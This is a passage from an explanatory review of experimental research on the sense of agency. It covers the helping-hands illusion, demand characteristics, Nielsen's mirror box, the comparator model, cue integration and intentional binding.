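Felt control averaged 2.47 in the four groups that heard the instructions in time and 1.76 in the two that heard them late or not at all, a statistically significant difference. Late instructions produced no more felt control than none, as the theory of apparent mental causation predicts for a thought that comes after the act. Copying the movements raised felt control further. Tapping did not clearly abolish the effect of the instructions, though the difference between the tapping group and the two groups with late or no instructions narrowly missed significance.

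Hearing the instructions at the same time as the helper, with nothing else to do, raised felt control by 0.95 in the first experiment and by 0.72 in the second, but by only 0.20 in the third. Wegner and colleagues never compare this group directly with the group that heard nothing, only as part of larger pools. Judging by the spread of the ratings, a gap of 0.20 between groups of 21 could easily be chance, but a true effect as large as that in the second experiment could also have produced it. So the third experiment neither confirms nor refutes the basic effect. The pooled result depends a good deal on the other groups, two of which were moving their own hands roughly in time with the arms in the mirror. The best evidence in it comes from the early group, who had no instruction to move and still scored 0.73 above the people who heard nothing.

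### How strong the feeling was

In all three experiments, every group's average rating of felt control was below 4, the midpoint of a scale on which 1 means no control at all. The highest average, 3.00, came from the people who heard the instructions in the first experiment. Hearing the instructions typically raised the average from a little under 2 to about 2.5. The previews strengthened a weak feeling of control but did not convince people that they were controlling someone else's arms.

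A few people with a strong feeling of control can raise the average of a group in which most feel none. In the second experiment, the preview group's ratings averaged 2.46 with a standard deviation of 1.28, so people did vary a fair amount. But even the groups with no preview averaged nearly 2, though they could not have controlled the arms. Some of that is probably reluctance to choose the lowest number on a scale.

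Wegner and his co-authors acknowledge that participants no doubt knew they could not control another person's arms, and seem to have answered the questions in an "as if" spirit. They take the low ratings as a sign of how much a visible rival cause matters. Participants did not mistake the helper's arms for their own, unlike people in an older experiment who were secretly shown someone else's hand. Wegner and his co-authors also compare the effect with sports fans who copy a favourite player's movements as if to help, and with a parent who feels a twinge of authorship when a child wins an award. The experiments did not test these comparisons.

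### Synaesthetes, red gloves and a shared task

Cioffi, Banissy and Moore later used the method in *'Am I moving?'* (2016) to test people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. About 1.6% of people have the condition. The researchers thought these people might be more open to the illusion because they blur the line between themselves and others.

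In Cioffi and colleagues' version of the procedure, the experimenter sat behind a curtain and showed one gloved hand at a time, making 16 gestures three times over. Each participant did one condition in which the gestures matched the instructions and one in which they did not. Matching increased the feeling of control in all participants, but more in the eight synaesthetes than in the eight others. The synaesthetes also reported more ownership of the arm whether or not the gestures matched. Cioffi and colleagues suggest that this stronger ownership might explain the stronger feeling of control, or that synaesthetes give more weight to what they see than to signals from inside the body. Both explanations are tentative because each group had only eight people. The groups also differed in average age (36 against 27) and sex, and the larger effect of matching in synaesthetes was only just statistically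 significant.

If a sense of owning a hand adds to the sense of controlling it, then making people feel that a hand is theirs should make them feel more in control of it. Cioffi, Hackett and Moore tested this in *Synchronous stimulation in the rubber hand illusion task* with 30 people, who came twice, a week apart. On each visit, an experimenter stroked a rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand, in sync one week and out of sync the other, and the participant then did the helping-hands task. The participant, the experimenter and the rubber hand all wore red gloves, to encourage the feeling of ownership to carry over from the rubber hand to the experimenter's.

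| After the rubber hand | Felt control, gestures matching | Felt control, not matching | Ownership, gestures matching | Ownership, not matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroked in time | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Stroked out of time | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Stroking in time raised ownership of the matching arm by almost a point. It raised felt control by only 0.3, and its effect on the gap between matching and mismatched gestures could easily have been chance. This further supports treating ownership and agency as separate, though a small effect on control could have gone undetected in 30 people. The result also differs from the original study, where previews did not reliably raise ownership. Average control ratings were also higher than in 2004, though still below 4. Cioffi and her co-authors had each participant experience both the matching and the mismatched gestures, which sharpens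 the contrast but also makes it easier to guess what the experiment is about.

In *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action*, van der Weiden, Porcu and Liepelt (2022) asked whether the feeling affects how people act. Each of the 48 participants sat with a confederate behind their left shoulder, and a black cloth hid both people's left arms. Both heard instructions for gestures, and the confederate's were either the same as the participant's or different. The participant made the right-hand gestures and the confederate made the left-hand ones. They then did a task together in which a diamond or a square appeared on the left or right of a screen. The participant pressed a key on the right for diamonds, and the confederate pressed a key on the left for squares.

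Participants responded about 10 milliseconds faster when the diamond was on their own side, although its position was irrelevant. The delay for diamonds on the partner's side usually disappears when people do their half of the task alone, so psychologists treat it as a sign that they are keeping the partner's part in mind. If feeling in control of the partner's arm blurred the boundary between the two people, matching instructions should have changed the delay, but they did not. People who heard matching instructions scored 3.71 on the agency questionnaire, against 2.35 for the others. But the score averages four answers, one of which was about how well they could predict the partner's movements. Anyone who hears the instructions can do that, so the score overstates the difference in felt control.

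After the last round of the task, the two groups no longer differed reliably, and Van der Weiden and colleagues conclude that the feeling did not last. But their figures suggest that the gap narrowed mainly because the feeling grew in the other group. The matching group scored 3.6 and 3.9 on the first two questionnaires and 3.6 on the third, while the other group rose from 1.9 to 3.0. By then both groups had watched the partner press a key for every square, so both could predict what the partner would do next. In a second experiment, with 85 people, the delay was somewhat shorter when the partner's presses were unpredictable, a result right on the border of significance. Being able to predict a partner may matter more for working together than feeling in control of the partner.

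### Giving the experimenter what she seems to want

A participant in the matching group hears "wave hello", sees a gloved hand wave where hers should be, and then reports how much control she felt. She could easily guess that the experimenter hopes she felt some. Martin Orne, who introduced the idea of demand characteristics in his work on hypnosis, thought that most participants want to be "good subjects" and help science. He also remarked that when a researcher gives the same test twice with something in between, even the dullest student knows that a change is expected. This concern applies more to Cioffi's design than to Wegner's, in which each person went through only one condition.

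Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish three things a cooperative participant might do. She might fake a feeling, imagine it, or actually produce it through what psychologists call phenomenological control. Lush, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *The phenomenological control scale*, define this as the ability to generate experiences that meet one's expectations. People differ stably in this ability, and researchers measure it by suggesting, for instance, that someone's arm is paralysed or that she can hear a sound that isn't there, then asking what she experienced. To her, the experience seems to come by itself. So participants may really feel some control over the arms because they sense that they are supposed to, and the objection doesn't require them to be lying.

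Most of the evidence for this comes from other illusions. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, found in samples of 156, 404 and 353 people that the trait was substantially related to reports of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion. In a NeuroBanter post, *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020), the researchers describe the rubber hand analysis as exploratory. The eight synaesthetes in the mirror experiment may therefore have reported more control and ownership partly because they are good at producing suggested experiences.

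*How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* (2025) reports four studies with 2,042 people. Phenomenological control accounted for much of two effects that seem to depend on belief: hearing sounds while watching silent movement, and the scalp tingling known as ASMR. In the last study, people who scored high on the trait experienced more or less of these effects depending on what the experimenters suggested. But the trait did not account for classic visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines. The studies did not test helping hands. Phenomenological control seems more likely to account for it than for the visual illusions, since people already know they do not control the arms, and the scale asks them about a faint feeling.

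### Two defences and how well they hold

Wegner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After the first experiment, they asked participants what they thought it was about, and no one could state the hypothesis. Corneille and Lush explain why this is weak reassurance. In a study by Nichols and Maner, participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted to knowing it when interviewed afterwards. Participants who want to help may think they should seem naive, and experimenters have reasons to want them to be naive. The objection also requires only that participants sensed the expected answer was not "none", even if they couldn't state the hypothesis.

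The skin response is the stronger defence because sweating seems hard to fake, but people can deliberately change their skin conductance, and it also responds to suggestion. In *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) asked whether people would know which way to change it. They described the rubber hand procedure to 45 people online, including a sudden knife stab to the rubber hand while electrodes recorded from the participant's real hand, and asked in which condition the experimenter would expect the higher reading. Forty-one chose the condition where the brushes moved in time with each other, which is the result researchers usually report.

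As Lush and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that participants could have guessed, not that their guesses produced the result. These people had also read about both conditions side by side. In *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?* (2022), Reader repeated an earlier survey of this kind with 58 people who had never heard of the illusion, showing them the two conditions separately. They too expected stronger effects when the brushes moved in time, but what they wrote before seeing the questionnaire suggested that its statements had given them some of those expectations. Reader also cites a reanalysis by Ehrsson and colleagues, which found that suggestible people gave higher ratings in the control condition as well. If suggestibility raises both ratings, it explains less of the difference between them.

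The guess is harder to make in the helping-hands experiment, where a participant had no other condition to compare with hers. She would have to work out that hearing correct instructions for some hand gestures should make her keep reacting to a rubber band when other people would have stopped. I doubt many people would get that far, so expectation is a less convincing explanation of the skin result than of the ratings. However, the skin result had no detectable connection with felt control, which weakens this defence.

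### Which parts of the effect survive

It is fairly well established that people report more control over someone else's arms when they hear matching instructions before the arms move, and researchers in other laboratories have found the same. The increase is modest in the original experiments and larger when each participant goes through both conditions. The timing and matching results do not settle what causes the increase. Wegner's theory predicts that late or wrong instructions will not raise felt control, but participants could also produce this pattern by using common sense to work out which answer fits.

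Tasks with a right answer are less open to the objection, because participants who want to please the experimenter have no reason to answer wrongly. Wegner and colleagues describe a 1999 study of patients with apraxia, a disorder that disrupts skilled voluntary movement. The patients tried to make finger movements, such as crossing the middle finger over the index finger, while watching a video of either their own hand or an experimenter's. When the experimenter's hand made the movement correctly, the patients often said the hand was theirs, though they generally could not make the movement themselves. They may have reasoned that the hand was probably their own because it did what they had intended, but the theory proposes that people make this kind of inference.

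It is still unclear whether healthy people in the smock feel any control or only say they do. If phenomenological control is at work, the feeling is real, and the dispute is over its cause. Wegner attributes it to the match between a thought and a movement, while the other account attributes it to a belief about what one is supposed to feel. An experimenter could separate the two by suggesting to participants that matching instructions make people feel less control. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* sets out a similar test for the rubber hand, using people in the top tenth for phenomenological control and suggesting to them the opposite of the usual pattern. If ratings of the helper's arms reversed under such a suggestion, expectation would be the better explanation. If they did not, the result would favor the match between thought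 and movement.

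## The substituted hand and the comparator model

Participants in the helping-hands experiments knew that the arms in the mirror belonged to someone else. In an earlier experiment, published in 1963, the Danish psychologist Torsten Ingemann Nielsen had participants watch the experimenter's hand draw a line while they believed the hand was their own.

### Nielsen's drawing box

In *Fremmedhånd-eksperimentet, kropsskema og kropsbillede* (roughly, "The alien-hand experiment, body schema and body image"), Brøsted (2002) describes the apparatus and reports a new run of the experiment in Copenhagen. The participant sits in a dark room wearing a white glove. She puts her hand into a large box through an opening near the bottom and looks down through a funnel in the top. When a light comes on inside, she has two seconds to trace a straight line printed on a sheet of paper.

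She does not know that the box contains a mirror, which the experimenter can tip up to 45 degrees. With the mirror down, she sees her own hand. With the mirror up, she sees the experimenter's hand in the same place, wearing a matching glove and drawing on an identical sheet. The experimenter sits behind a curtain, supposedly so that his facial expressions won't influence her, and deliberately draws to the left or right of the line.

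Nielsen's participants thought the hand they saw was their own even when it clearly went off course. They moved their own hand the other way to correct it, which had no effect on the line they saw. Some said it felt strange, or that an outside force seemed to be pulling their hand. Nielsen concluded that vision generally dominates the sense of movement that comes from muscles and joints.

In Brøsted's version, each person drew eight lines and saw her own hand only on the third. He had tested 24 people when he wrote, four of them women with bulimia. After the first line, participants laughed and said it had come out crooked because they were nervous, had stopped concentrating or had lost control of their hand. From the second line on, some kept blaming themselves ("I'm so clumsy"), while others suspected the paper, the gloves, a magnet or a mirror. When they saw their own hand on the third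 line, most said they were getting the hang of it.

The people who called themselves clumsy did not feel in control of the movement they saw, but they thought they had made it, and made it badly. In fact, they had not made it. One woman claimed a movement when she had made none at all. When the light came on, she left her hand at the starting point but saw a hand drawing. She said that it was as if she hadn't been drawing, "but of course I was".

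Others felt that they were not causing the movement they saw. One woman said that she could feel her hand going straight but see it going somewhere else, so the experimenter must be cheating. She was right when she said, "I didn't do that." A woman in the bulimia group said that she and her hand had become two beings, that the hand did what it wanted while she looked on, and that she often felt like this in daily life. Brøsted calls his analysis preliminary and does not count how many people reacted in each way, so his reports show the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

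### How large an error goes unnoticed

Nielsen's participants corrected the hand they saw, but did they know how they were moving their own? Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) studied this without a second person in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*. Thirteen people used a stylus to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and reflected a computer's display of the line. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to one side, so the hand had to veer to the other side to make the line look straight.

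Participants' hands did this consistently. With a tilt of 10 degrees, someone drawing a line of, say, 20 centimetres would finish about 3.5 centimetres off to the side. But when Fourneret and Jeannerod asked after each trial which way the hand had gone, people grossly underestimated how far it had veered, and nine of the thirteen also got the direction wrong. In case the difficulty was in putting the movement into words, the researchers ran a second session in which participants closed their eyes and drew the direction they thought their hand had moved, but they did no better.

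Fourneret and Jeannerod's conclusion that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate may be too strong. Participants had tried to draw a straight line and could see a straight line, so they had little reason to attend to a faint feeling in the arm that suggested otherwise. Brøsted's participant who accused him of cheating was aware of such a feeling, although the deviation she saw may have been larger. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants were also right that they had drawn the line, but wrong about the movement they had made to draw it.

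People can miss larger distortions too. In the tracking task of *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, participants could not tell a rotation of 20 degrees from no rotation, although it made their tracking less accurate. They noticed a rotation of 60 degrees. Only the larger rotation left an after-effect when the experimenters removed it halfway through a movement.

### Telling one's own hand from another's

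In *Looking for the agent*, Daprati, Franck and colleagues (1997) had 30 healthy people and 30 people with schizophrenia make simple finger and wrist movements without seeing their hand directly. A television screen showed them either their own hand, an experimenter's hand making the same movement, or an experimenter's hand making a different one. Gloves disguised any difference between the hands. Participants then said whether the hand on the screen was theirs.

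In the hard trials, the experimenter's hand made the same movement as the participant's. Healthy people wrongly claimed the hand as their own on about 30% of these trials. Patients without delusions of influence, the belief that an outside force is controlling one's actions, claimed it on 57%, and patients with such delusions on 80%. Someone guessing would claim it half the time, so the patients with delusions leaned towards claiming the hand.

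A follow-up that Moore describes varied the mismatch between the movements of the hand on the screen and the person's own. Participants moved a joystick while looking in a mirror at a computer-drawn hand, which appeared to be where their own hand was. The drawn hand sometimes moved at an angle of 5 to 40 degrees from the participant's movement, or lagged behind it by 50 to 500 milliseconds. After each movement, participants said whether what they had seen exactly matched what they had done.

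Healthy people generally accepted the movement as theirs up to a deviation of about 15 degrees or a lag of 100 to 150 milliseconds. Patients with delusions of influence accepted it until the deviation reached 30 degrees or more. Patients with and without these delusions noticed a lag only when it reached about 300 milliseconds. Only the insensitivity to angle therefore seemed specific to the delusions, but this finding rests on six patients. The analysis also excluded five other patients who had accepted nearly all the tilted movements, on the grounds that they could not do the task. None of the five had delusions of influence, so excluding them made the two patient groups look more different.

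### The comparator model, step by step

The comparator model is an attempt to explain such results by the way the body controls movement. It holds that an action feels self-made when its sensory result matches what the motor system predicted. In the case of a woman drawing a straight line, the steps are these:

1. **Goal.** She intends to draw a line straight ahead.
2. **Motor command.** Her motor system turns the goal into commands to the muscles of her arm and hand.
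3. **Copy of the command.** As the commands go out, her motor system keeps a copy, known as the efference copy.
4. **Predicted sensation.** From the copy, her brain works out where her hand is about to be, and what she should see and feel when it gets there. Researchers call the process that does this a forward model.
5. **Actual sensation.** Her hand moves, and signals from her eyes, skin and joints arrive a moment later.
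6. **Comparison.** If the actual sensation matches the predicted one, she feels that she made the movement. If it does not, she doesn't.

The idea of a copied command is much older than research on the sense of agency. Farrer (2008) traces it to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz and to work on animals around 1950. Eye movements illustrate it. The world seems to stay still when people move their eyes in the ordinary way, but seems to jump if they gently push the side of one eye with a finger. The image slides across the retina both times, but only the ordinary movement comes with a command that the brain can use to predict the slide.

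Prediction helps people control their movements as well as tell self from other. Signals from the eyes and limbs take time to arrive, so a person who waited for them before correcting a movement would always be late. With a prediction, the motor system can compare where the hand is about to be with where it should be, and adjust the command before the error happens. It can also compare the hand's final position with the goal and correct any error afterwards.

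This separation helps to explain Fourneret and Jeannerod's result. The corrections that kept the line looking straight came from comparing the hand's course with the goal, while the feeling of having drawn the line depended on how well the prediction matched what happened. A deviation of 10 degrees was apparently too small to disturb that feeling. According to Farrer, people become aware that their control has failed in some way only when the discrepancy is large enough. The model needs such a threshold because no prediction is exact, and without one people would often disown their own actions.

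Nahab, Kundu and colleagues (2010), in *The Neural Processes Underlying Self-Agency*, measured how felt control changes when what people see only partly matches their own movements. Twenty people wore a glove full of sensors and tapped their fingers in a fixed order while watching a simulated hand. A computer mixed their movements with a recording, so that they had 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% control of the hand. They did this in a brain scanner, then again outside it, where they rated their control from 0 to 100%. Their ratings were within five points of the truth when they had full control or none. They overestimated their control at 75% (rating it 90%) and 50% (66%), and underestimated it at 25% (16%).

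In the scanner, Nahab and colleagues found several brain regions where activity rose steadily as control fell, and none where it rose steadily with control. This is what one would expect if the brain detects mismatches and treats a movement as one's own when it finds none. One group of regions responded earlier than another, and they suggest that the early group detects the mismatch and the later group brings it to awareness. But the scanner took only one picture every two seconds, so this order is approximate at best.

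### Self-tickling and delusions of control

The model explains why people can hardly tickle themselves. When a woman strokes her own palm, her motor system predicts the touch, and the predicted part of the sensation feels weaker. When someone else strokes it, there is no motor command to copy, so she feels the touch at full strength. Moore notes that the effects of voluntary movements feel weaker than those of passive ones, in which something else moves the person's body. This supports the model, because the body moves in both cases but only voluntary movement involves a motor command.

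Chris Frith and other psychologists have used the same model to explain delusions of control in schizophrenia. The patient who felt no control over his fingers as they picked up a pen still picked it up competently, so his goal and motor command were presumably intact. But if the prediction was missing or wrong, the sensations of his moving hand would have been unexpected, as they would be if someone else had moved it. Two findings fit this explanation. People with such symptoms are poor at correcting movements they cannot see, which requires prediction. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, who worked with Frith on self-tickling, also found that the sensation of touches patients produce themselves is not weakened in the usual way.

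The experiments with substituted hands fit the explanation less well than they first seem to. Patients with delusions of control disown movements they made, but the patients who watched a screen claimed movements they had not made. If faulty predictions were constantly producing false mismatches, the patients in the joystick experiment should often have rejected the drawn hand when it copied them faithfully. The typical patient made this error in only one of twelve trials, the same as healthy people.

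A vague prediction would explain the patients' errors better than a wrong one. If a woman has only a rough idea of where her hand should be, many different movements will seem to fit, and she will accept another person's hand as hers. But then it is not clear why her own hand should ever feel alien. Posada, Franck and colleagues (2007) use recordings of brain activity to suggest that patients' trouble with recognising actions could come from early visual processing, 100 to 300 milliseconds after the image appears, and not from the later processing expected to compare the image with an intention. If so, the screen experiments may provide little evidence for or against the comparator model.

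### Control without a match, and without a movement

The comparator model starts with a motor command, so it cannot explain a feeling of authorship when there was no command. People in Wegner's smock reported a little control over the helper's arms even when no one had told them to move their own. More strikingly, Brøsted's participant who left her hand at the starting point still decided that she had drawn the line, though she sent no command to draw and can have had no prediction of drawing. The model has the same difficulty with choices and ideas, because a person who claims a decision as her own has no sensation in her muscles or skin to compare with a prediction.

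A missing limb is an intermediate case. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) describes work with amputees who still feel the limb they have lost. They move the healthy limb in front of a mirror placed so that its reflection appears where the lost one would be. Many then feel that the missing limb is there again and that they can move it at will. They issue a command and see a matching movement, but receive no sensation from the limb itself. The comparator model can account for this if a visual match is enough, but it then has to explain why the lack of signals from the muscles and joints does not count as a mismatch.

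The comparator model also has trouble explaining why people feel they caused effects at a distance. When a woman flips a light switch, the copy of the command that moves her finger can predict how the switch will feel, but it does not by itself predict that a lamp will come on across the room. Defenders of the model can reply that she has learned the connection and now predicts the light too. But anyone beside her who knows the switch can predict the light just as well, so that prediction does not identify her as the cause. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, make the more limited and more defensible claim that the sense of agency for movements can be driven mainly by motor signals.

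People often claim a movement as their own even when what they see does not match what they expected. The participants who called themselves clumsy saw a hand go where they had not sent it and blamed themselves. This is sensible, because people do slip, spill things and miss. A mismatch shows that something has not gone as planned, but not that someone else caused it. Penton, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits*, cite a study in which people readily noticed that a delay had altered what they saw, but were much less likely to attribute the movement to another person than when it went off at an angle.

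Penton and colleagues also tested which features of a distorted movement lower felt control. Participants used a laptop's trackpad to guide a cursor up a winding shape, then rated how much control they had. In one version, the cursor sometimes froze while they were moving and sometimes moved while they were still. In another, it strayed from the path they steered. A third version varied how predictable the straying was while keeping its size constant. Felt control depended on how consistently the cursor moved and stopped when they did, and on how far it strayed. The predictability of the straying made no reliable difference in the original groups or in a smaller replication.

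If the sense of agency depended only on whether events matched predictions, a predictable error should have reduced it less than an unpredictable one. But each attempt lasted only six seconds, and the motor system may need longer to learn a new relation between hand and cursor. Participants may have known what the cursor would do while their motor systems kept predicting its usual movement.

### Combining the signs of authorship

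The theory of apparent mental causation, in which people infer authorship from a thought that fits the action, explains many of the cases that the comparator model misses, but it barely addresses bodily signals. Moore and his colleagues proposed reconciling the two theories through cue integration. In their account, the brain combines thoughts, bodily signals and any other evidence of who acted, and gives more weight to the more reliable cues.

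The usual way to make "more reliable" exact comes from statistics. Each cue gives an estimate, and its standard deviation (σ) measures how much the estimate would scatter if the same situation occurred many times. The square of the standard deviation is the variance. Each cue then counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance:

weight of a cue = (1/σ² for that cue) ÷ (the sum of 1/σ² over all cues)

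Suppose a woman in a box like Nielsen's sees a gloved hand veer slightly off the line. On a scale from 0 ("someone else moved that hand") to 1 ("I moved it"), the feeling from her muscles and joints gives an estimate of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Vision gives 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. These numbers are invented.

For body sense, 1/σ² is 1/0.04 = 25. For vision, it is 1/0.01 = 100. The weights are therefore 25/125 = 0.2 and 100/125 = 0.8, and the combined estimate is

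(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68

She leans towards thinking that she moved the hand, although her arm gives her good grounds to doubt it.

The rule is sensible because no other weighting gives a less variable estimate, provided the errors in the two cues are independent. If body sense has weight w and vision has 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is w² × 0.04 + (1 − w)² × 0.01. This is smallest when w = 0.01 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.2, the same weight as before. The combined variance is then 0.008, so the standard deviation is about 0.09, slightly lower than the 0.1 for vision alone.

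Changing a cue's reliability can reverse the conclusion even if neither cue's estimate changes. If the light in the box were so dim that the standard deviation of vision rose to 0.4, its 1/σ² would fall to 6.25 and the combined estimate would be 10 ÷ 31.25 = 0.32. The woman would then lean towards thinking the hand was someone else's. If the light stayed bright but the standard deviation of her body sense rose to 0.4, the combined estimate would rise to about 0.76.

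The patients resemble that last case. Moore reports that people with schizophrenia relied more on what they saw than on bodily signals when judging their movements, and that their motor predictions are unreliable. Cue integration therefore explains why they claim the experimenter's hand more readily than healthy people do, but it does not obviously explain delusions of control. A patient who picks up a pen sees her hand do what she meant it to, so if she relies mainly on vision, the movement should feel like hers.

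Moore's other main evidence comes from intentional binding, the implicit measure based on judgements of time. In one experiment people pressed a key that was sometimes followed by a tone. When the tone was very likely, binding occurred even on trials where no tone sounded. When it was unlikely, binding occurred only if the tone sounded. People seemed to rely on the prediction when it was dependable and on the outcome when it was not. This shift is in the direction the theory predicts, but it does not show that the weights followed the inverse of the variance.

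### What cue integration rules out

Cue integration is hard to refute if any cue can be given any weight after the results are in, because it can then explain almost any result. If a participant in Nielsen's box says the hand is hers, the explanation is that vision was the more reliable cue for her, and if she says it isn't, that her body sense was. Penton's finding on predictability can also be explained by supposing that people gave predictability little weight.

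The theory does rule out some results if researchers first measure how reliable each cue is. They could test how consistently people judge whose hand it is from vision alone and from body sense alone, then give them both cues together. In the invented example, with no other cues, the combined judgement would have to fall between 0.2 and 0.8, at about 0.68. Blurring the picture would have to reduce the influence of vision, and judgements from both cues together should scatter less than judgements from vision alone. Moore wrote in 2016 that the theory still needed a more thorough examination, and his evidence for it is of the looser, directional kind.

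The rule also assumes that both cues are about the same event. In the example they differ by 0.6. If they were two independent readings of one quantity, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Someone faced with it would do better to suspect a trick, as Brøsted's participant did when she told him he was cheating, than to average the cues. So the theory needs a further rule for when people stop combining cues and conclude that the hand they see is not their own.

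Cue integration is harder still to apply to beliefs and prior thoughts. An experimenter can blur a picture by a known amount and measure the effect on people's judgements, but it is much less clear how to measure the variance of a thought about a swan, or of the belief that nobody else is in the room. Until someone finds a way, cue integration can make only loose predictions about choices and ideas, though it makes exact ones about hands on screens.

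## The clock experiment and intentional binding

Moore's case for cue integration relies partly on intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between a voluntary act and its effect. For example, when people tap an icon on a slow phone and the app opens after a short wait, they judge the tap to be later and the opening to be earlier than if either had happened alone, according to *Temporal binding past the Libet clock* (2020). Researchers have used this effect as an implicit measure of agency for two decades, but several recent experiments suggest that it measures something else.

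### The rotating clock hand

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras first reported the effect in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002). Nine people watched a clock hand go round a dial on a computer screen every 2.56 seconds, so each "minute" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. They pressed a key with the right index finger whenever they liked, without choosing the moment in advance. The clock stopped a second or two later, and they reported where the hand had been when they pressed.

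In each of the four baseline conditions, participants judged the time of a single event: their own key press, a twitch of the right hand, a click or a tone. The experimenters caused the twitch with a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls hand movements. The click came from the same device, aimed at a part of the brain where a pulse causes no movement. In the paired conditions, a tone followed the press, twitch or click after 250 milliseconds. Participants judged the time of the first event and the time of the tone in separate blocks of 40 trials.

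The table gives the average errors in milliseconds. A plus sign means people placed the event later than it happened, and a minus sign means earlier. When the tone came alone, they placed it 15 milliseconds late.

| First event | Error when alone | Error with a tone after it | Shift | Error for the tone after it | Shift of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +6 | +21 | +15 | −31 | −46 |
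| Forced twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 | +46 | +31 |
| Click only | +32 | +25 | −7 | +7 | −8 |

The binding score for the key press is the sum of two shifts, each measured from where people place the event when it comes alone. They placed the press 6 milliseconds late when it came alone and 21 late when a tone followed 250 milliseconds later, a shift of 15 milliseconds towards the tone. They placed the tone 15 milliseconds late when it came alone and 31 early when it followed the press, a shift of 46 milliseconds towards the press. The score is 15 + 46 = 61 milliseconds. From the baselines, people should have placed the press and the tone 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 milliseconds apart, but they placed them 250 − 31 − 21 = 198 apart, which is 61 less.

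By the same calculation, the gap grew by 58 milliseconds for the forced twitch, from 182 to 240, and hardly changed for the click. Haggard and colleagues speculate that people separate a forced movement from what follows it because they cannot plausibly have caused the sequence, and that this separation may be how people experience an event as not their own doing.

That reading depends heavily on the baselines. When a tone followed the movement, people judged the gap to be 198 milliseconds after a press and 240 after a twitch, a difference of 42. The two binding scores differ by 119 milliseconds, and the other 77 come from the baselines, mainly because people judged a twitch on its own to have happened so late. Adding a tone moved their judgement of the twitch closer to its true time, which could be called improved accuracy as easily as repulsion, although their judgement of the tone moved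 further from its true time.

Haggard and colleagues also considered whether attention could explain the results, since people tend to judge an event they are attending to as earlier than it was. But that bias was recently estimated at about 12 milliseconds, and a simple bias like this would not make the press seem later and the tone earlier. Recordings from the hand muscles gave no sign that people pressed more sluggishly when they expected a tone.

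A second experiment, with 12 students, varied the delay. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, people judged the tone to be 97 milliseconds earlier than at baseline after a delay of 250 milliseconds, 35 earlier after 450 and 11 earlier after 650. When the delays were mixed, the shift was 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and absent at the other two. Binding therefore seems to depend on the effect coming soon and at a predictable time. It also varies a good deal between groups. In the first experiment, people had judged the tone to be only 46 milliseconds early after the same 250-millisecond delay.

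### Estimating the gap directly

Many later researchers dropped the clock. In the simpler version, a participant presses a key, hears a tone after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and either estimates the delay in milliseconds or holds down a key for as long as she thinks it lasted. People are poor at judging such short times, so researchers compare her answers with her judgements of a gap between two events she only observed.

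In one experiment in *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024), participants estimated delays of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, which average 467. Their estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when they pressed a virtual button themselves and 308 when the button went down on its own. Both averages are far too short, and the binding effect is the 37-millisecond difference between them.

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, describe the usual explanation for binding, in which an internal timer gives off regular pulses and a counter adds them up. For example, a timer that gives off 100 pulses a second would produce 40 in 400 milliseconds. If it slowed to 90 a second between an act and its effect, the count would be 36 and the gap would seem to last 360 milliseconds. Alternatively, the timer may keep its pace while the person misses some pulses because she is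 attending to her action. In that case, any demanding task should shorten the estimate, whether or not she feels in control.

The clock and the direct estimate may not measure the same thing. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which people's binding scores on the two did not correlate.

### Why researchers adopted it

Binding seemed to avoid the main problems with ratings of control, most importantly demand characteristics. Someone reporting the position of a clock hand has no obvious way to tell how her answer relates to her sense of control, and people seem unaware that their judgements have shifted.

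Researchers also had reasons to link binding to agency. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) list three in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*: binding is usually stronger when people move than when someone else moves them, it appears only within certain delays, and it is disturbed in some patients whose sense of agency is abnormal, such as people with schizophrenia who have delusions of control. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* (2021) proposes using binding to study how compulsion feels, which people may find especially hard to report.

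These findings show that voluntary acts often produce binding. To infer agency from binding, one needs the converse, that little else produces it.

### Causes that nobody willed

The psychologist Marc Buehner argues that people bind any two events they take to be cause and effect. The argument goes back to Hume, who thought people infer causes partly from how close together events are. If causes and effects usually come close together, someone who believes that one event caused another has reason to expect a short gap between them. When her sense of the timing is vague, that expectation can shorten her estimate.

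Buehner and Gruffydd Humphreys found in 2009 that a deliberate act did not produce binding when it did not cause the event that followed. In 2012 Buehner found binding between a mechanical cause and its effect when nobody acted. In a 2015 version of the clock experiment, he had a machine force people's fingers down on the key. Binding still occurred but was weaker than for voluntary presses. According to *Methodological Factors Involved in the Study of Temporal Binding* (2020), some researchers therefore prefer the neutral name "temporal binding".

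Intention might still increase binding beyond the effect of causation, but a fair test has to give people the same information about when the interval began. A person who presses a key feels exactly when it goes down, while someone watching a machine does not, so any extra binding could come from this better information.

### The hand that moved by itself

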